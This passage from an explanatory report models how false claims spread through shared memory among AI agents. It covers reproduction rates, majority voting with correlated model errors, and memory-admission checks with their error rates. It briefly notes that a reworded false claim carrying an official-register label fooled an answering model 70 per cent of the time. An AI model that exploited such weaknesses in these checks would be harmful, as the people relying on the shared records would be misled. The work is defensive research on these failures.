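The long-run daily total is Np × λTq/(1 − λTqw). If the number of outputs N or the false-output rate p falls by 1 per cent, the total also falls by 1 per cent.

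The write-back fraction w affects the total only through the denominator, 1 − R. In the invented system, lowering w by 1 per cent reduces R from 0.8 to 0.792 and raises 1 − R from 0.2 to 0.208, so the total falls by about 4 per cent. For any R below 1, a small percentage cut in w reduces the total by about R/(1 − R) times that percentage.

The reuse rate λ, retention time T and adoption probability q appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A 1 per cent cut in any of them therefore reduces the total by about

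1 + R/(1 − R) = 1/(1 − R) per cent,

which is 5 per cent when R is 0.8. These percentages, which economists call elasticities, rise steeply as R approaches 1:

| R | N or p | λ, T or q | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

These figures hold only for small changes. In the invented system, cutting the retention time by 10 per cent reduces the total by 36 per cent rather than 50 per cent, while lengthening it by 10 per cent raises the total by 83 per cent.

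When R is small, few contaminated decisions come from copies, so shortening the chains does little to reduce contamination. At R = 0.1, a 1 per cent cut in retention is hardly better than a 1 per cent cut in the error rate, and a cut in write-back is almost useless. Write-back matters more than the error rate only when R is above 0.5. A check that stops seeds as well as copies has an effect of 1/(1 − R).

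Costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose that lowering the error rate by 1 per cent costs $1,000 and shortening retention by 1 per cent costs $6,000. When R = 0.8, $6,000 reduces contamination by about 6 per cent if spent on accuracy and 5 per cent if spent on shortening retention. Retention is the better purchase only when R is above 0.83, so a developer who knows only that R lies between 0.7 and 0.9 can't tell which to choose.

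How much each factor can change also matters. A new model might make a tenth as many errors, which would reduce the total from 2,000 to 200 a day. To get the same result from retention alone, the company would have to delete false records after about 7 days instead of 20.

### The benefit of reading records

People and agents consult records because most of them are true and save work. Suppose that true records in the invented system also last 20 days and have as many readers as false ones. Consumers then read records about 10 million times a day, with one contaminated decision for every 5,000 readings.

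The risk per extra reading is higher than this average. With 1 per cent more reuse, consumers make 100,000 more readings and about 100 more contaminated decisions, or about one per 1,000 extra readings.

If one contaminated decision does as much harm as 3,000 readings do good, the shared store is worth having, but consumers read it too often. The best reuse rate would be about 0.41 readings a day instead of 0.5. Consumers would lose 18 per cent of their readings, and contaminated decisions would fall by more than half, to about 940 a day. The company could first cut the readings that save the least, for example by having agents open the original certificate whenever it is easy to find.

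### Enough neighbours to outvote errors

Agents can also use each other's answers to correct mistakes, which requires communication links. Niu and colleagues ask when a group can have enough links to do this without having so many that a false claim spreads.

In the model of the benefit, each agent has one answer of its own and receives one from each neighbour. Every answer has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. The agent takes the majority answer and breaks ties with a coin toss. The minimum number of neighbours needed to reach a target accuracy is k*.

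For the risk, let τ be the average number of times that an agent spreading a false claim exposes one particular neighbour to it before correcting itself. If every agent has k neighbours and adopts the claim with probability q at each exposure, then

R = qτk.

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, the target is 90 per cent, and τ is 0.12. These assumptions give the following values:

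| Neighbours | Accuracy of the majority | R if q = 1/6 | R if q = 1/3 | R if q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 31 | 96% | 0.62 | 1.24 | 2.48 |

Agents need 16 neighbours to reach 90 per cent accuracy, since 14 or 15 give only 88.7 per cent. If q is 1/6, R stays below 1 even when all 32 agents communicate with one another. If q is 1/3, each agent can have 16 to 24 neighbours. If q is 2/3, no number of neighbours gives 90 per cent accuracy while keeping R below 1, so the company would have to accept 87 per cent accuracy with 12 neighbours or make its agents less credulous. The highest q that allows 16 neighbours is 1/(0.12 × 16), or 0.52.

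In a network with two-way links of equal strength, changing the layout cannot bring R below qτk* if every agent has at least k* neighbours. This is the first connectivity theorem. It holds because R is qτ times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and this eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. When qτk* is 1 or more, every layout that is accurate enough is at or above the threshold. When it is less than 1, the safest accurate layout gives every agent exactly k* neighbours, if such a network exists.

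The two halves of the argument are hard to reconcile. An agent that took the majority of 17 answers wouldn't adopt a claim just because one neighbour repeated it. The theorem therefore suits agents that vote on some questions and accept single messages on others.

#### When each sender has a fixed budget

As mentioned earlier, more neighbours don't raise R if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among them. If a spreading agent causes b exposures in total and has k neighbours, each neighbour receives b/k exposures, so

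R = q × k × b/k = qb.

The number of neighbours cancels out. The second theorem extends this result to any layout in which every agent has at least one other agent to write to and all agents are equally likely to adopt the claim. A spreading agent anywhere in such a layout causes b exposures and, while the claim is rare, qb adoptions.

With b = 1.8 and q = 1/3, R is 0.6 whether each agent has 4 neighbours or 31. The layout can still affect how far a claim spreads in a small group. In simulations with R fixed at 1.2, at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the claim in 16 to 28 per cent of runs, depending on the number of neighbours.

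A fixed budget may also remove the benefit of having neighbours. If the budget covers the answers that agents vote on, each agent receives 1.8 answers on average instead of 16, so a majority vote can't be much more accurate than a single agent.

### Do agents make independent mistakes?

The 90 per cent figure assumes that votes are independent, which Niu and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of real models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this assumption with 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

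Li and Hai treat each model's judgement as the sum of a part that all models share and a part of its own. More voters average out the individual parts but not the shared one. If each voter is right with probability a, and the judgements have correlation ρ, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

as the group grows, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

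For openly available models from different developers, ρ averaged about 0.58 when the right decision was to accept and 0.60 when it was to reject. Here ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgements, and at 65 per cent accuracy it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the votes themselves. In the 32-agent example, even an unlimited number of neighbours would raise accuracy only from 65 per cent to Φ(0.385/0.76) = Φ(0.51), or about 69 per cent, where 0.385 is Φ⁻¹(0.65) and 0.76 is √0.58. Reaching 90 per cent would require either ρ below 0.09 or agents that are each right about 84 per cent of the time on their own.

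The group would do even worse if all agents ran on the same model. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples made almost no difference.

Other tests also found little benefit from combining many models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were about as useful as 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The weaker models may explain part of this gap. But models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

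Correlation doesn't always limit how much voting can help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the majority in a very large group is wrong only on questions where a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared weaknesses make some questions harder but don't make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, adding voters still helps, though more slowly.

If agents' errors are strongly correlated, every layout may miss Niu and colleagues' accuracy target. A company would then do better with few links, because each additional link adds hardly any accuracy and, if the rate per link is fixed, raises R.

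### Checking claims before they enter shared memory

A check that keeps false claims out of a store can also reject true ones.

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well the available context supports a claim. The model rated each claim five times, and the claim entered memory if its average rating was at least 0.7. In the main tests, half the claims were false. For tests on real conversations, they made each false claim by changing one detail of a true one, such as the country somebody had moved from.

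The share of stored claims that were false fell from 50 per cent to between 19 and 40 per cent, depending on the model and the conversations. Together with the share of true claims stored, these figures imply the following error rates:

| Model | Long conversations: false claims admitted | True claims lost | Shorter conversations: false claims admitted | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 42% | 54% | 7% |
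| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 34% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 48% | 63% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 32% | 44% | 7% |

The threshold for Gemma and Scout rose as the memory filled. The check rejected more true claims in long conversations because their support was often indirect or scattered over many messages. It admitted "Melanie is into pottery" because pottery was one of her several hobbies, although the claim was false as an answer to the original question.

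On five short invented texts, the check with Qwen admitted almost no false claims and lost no true ones. The word overlap between answers based on the memory and the correct answers rose from 0.47 to 0.84. Zhang and Li consider these results an upper limit, because the texts were unambiguous and some false claims contained the words "which is incorrect". On the real conversations, the scores hardly changed, but the researchers had put the true claims into memory beforehand, so the effect of the check couldn't be measured from the answers. The five ratings took about a third of a second per claim.

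False claims are much rarer in the invented system, at one output in 10,000. If a check let through 30 per cent of false claims and lost 42 per cent of true ones, contaminated decisions would fall from 2,000 to about 160 a day, or to 600 if the same false claims passed every time. The company would also lose 420,000 true records a day, which consumers would have read 4.2 million times. That is between 2,300 and 3,000 lost readings for each contaminated decision avoided. The check would barely be worth using if one contaminated decision did as much harm as 3,000 readings do good.

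How strict a check should be therefore depends on how common false claims are and how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Li and Hai chose the number of votes needed for acceptance on this basis instead of always using a majority, and average losses fell by 16 per cent. Most of the gain came from accounting for the loss from each kind of mistake, and about a fifth from allowing for correlated errors.

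#### Errors that agents make themselves

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 391 memories that language models had written from long conversations. The conversations didn't support 78 of them, or 20 per cent. In one case, a woman hoped to establish a sports academy, but the memory stated that she was already building it.

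Automatic checks admitted 59 to 90 per cent of the unsupported memories and 84 to 97 per cent of the supported ones, depending on the model and method. Showing the checker more of the conversation helped it keep supported memories but didn't reliably help it reject unsupported ones.

More detailed checking can lead a checker to reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao asked the checker to confirm four additional facts, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93 to 3 per cent with Gemma and from 97 to 36 per cent with Llama, but hardly changed with Qwen.

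Losing a valid memory can be as harmful as storing a distorted one. On questions that depended on the memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. However, a missing memory can't spread contamination, because it can't be copied.

#### Rules for a shared store

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared admission rules in groups of six agents. Over six rounds, the agents read invented source documents and the shared store, and proposed claims for storage. A separate model then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models, which gave these ranges:

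| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims lost | False answers | Correct answers, where the scenario contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 0% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 4–90% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model approves it | 33–100% | 0–68% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| A recent official source supports it, without contradiction | 12–16% | 52–87% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
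| Two apparently independent sources support it | 12–31% | 87–95% | 11–18% | 17% |

Only the official-source rule kept false answers below 10 per cent while allowing correct answers in more than half of the scenarios. But the rule relied on a label, so when a reworded copy of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the answering model gave the false answer 70 per cent of the time.

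The share of false claims a rule admits can be a poor guide to how many false answers result. With Llama, the rule that required one supporting source rejected 89 per cent of false claims, yet false answers fell only from 47 to 45 per cent. The agents had proposed the same false claims many times, and admitting a claim once was enough to produce a false answer. Repetition also explains how the official-source rule could reject 87 per cent of Llama's true claims and still allow correct answers in 65 per cent of scenarios.

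Rejecting true claims can make the answering model more likely to repeat the false ones that remain. When the store contained one false claim and no true one on the subject, the model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. When the store also contained a true claim, the model gave only the false value in 15 per cent of cases and both values in another 29 per cent. A strict check may therefore lower w but raise q. The evidence that true claims protect against false ones comes from one type of scenario, in which an official source later confirmed the truth.

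Copying contributed little to the false claims in these stores. When Li and colleagues admitted every claim to the store but stopped the agents from reading it, the number of false claims written in 60 scenarios stayed at 33 with Qwen and fell from 28 to 27 with Claude Opus 5. Most false claims came directly from the source documents, so the rules helped mainly by stopping these seeds.

### When agreement is a poor test of truth

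Suppose two sources are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 84 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, as they did for copies of one model in the prediction market discussed earlier, a shared answer is right only 73 per cent of the time. If one source copied the other, a shared answer is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as an answer from one source alone.

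Li and colleagues tested whether a rule that requires two independent sources can tell these situations apart. They gave an agent a true or false claim together with a second source that repeated it. They also tried a version of the rule with perfect knowledge of which source had copied which:

| Second source | Ordinary rule: false claims stored | True claims stored | Perfect knowledge of copying: false claims stored | True claims stored |
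|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent restatement | 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 to 40 scenarios. The ordinary rule detected exact copies but usually counted reworded copies as independent sources. Perfect information about copying fixed this, but the rule then rejected any claim whose second source was a copy, whether the claim was true or false. It also still stored false claims that two independent sources supported.

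Agreement between sources is most useful when they would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. In the supplier case, a second agent that reads the same blurred scan may make the same mistake. Calling the office that issued the certificate is a better check because the person who answers doesn't rely on the scan.
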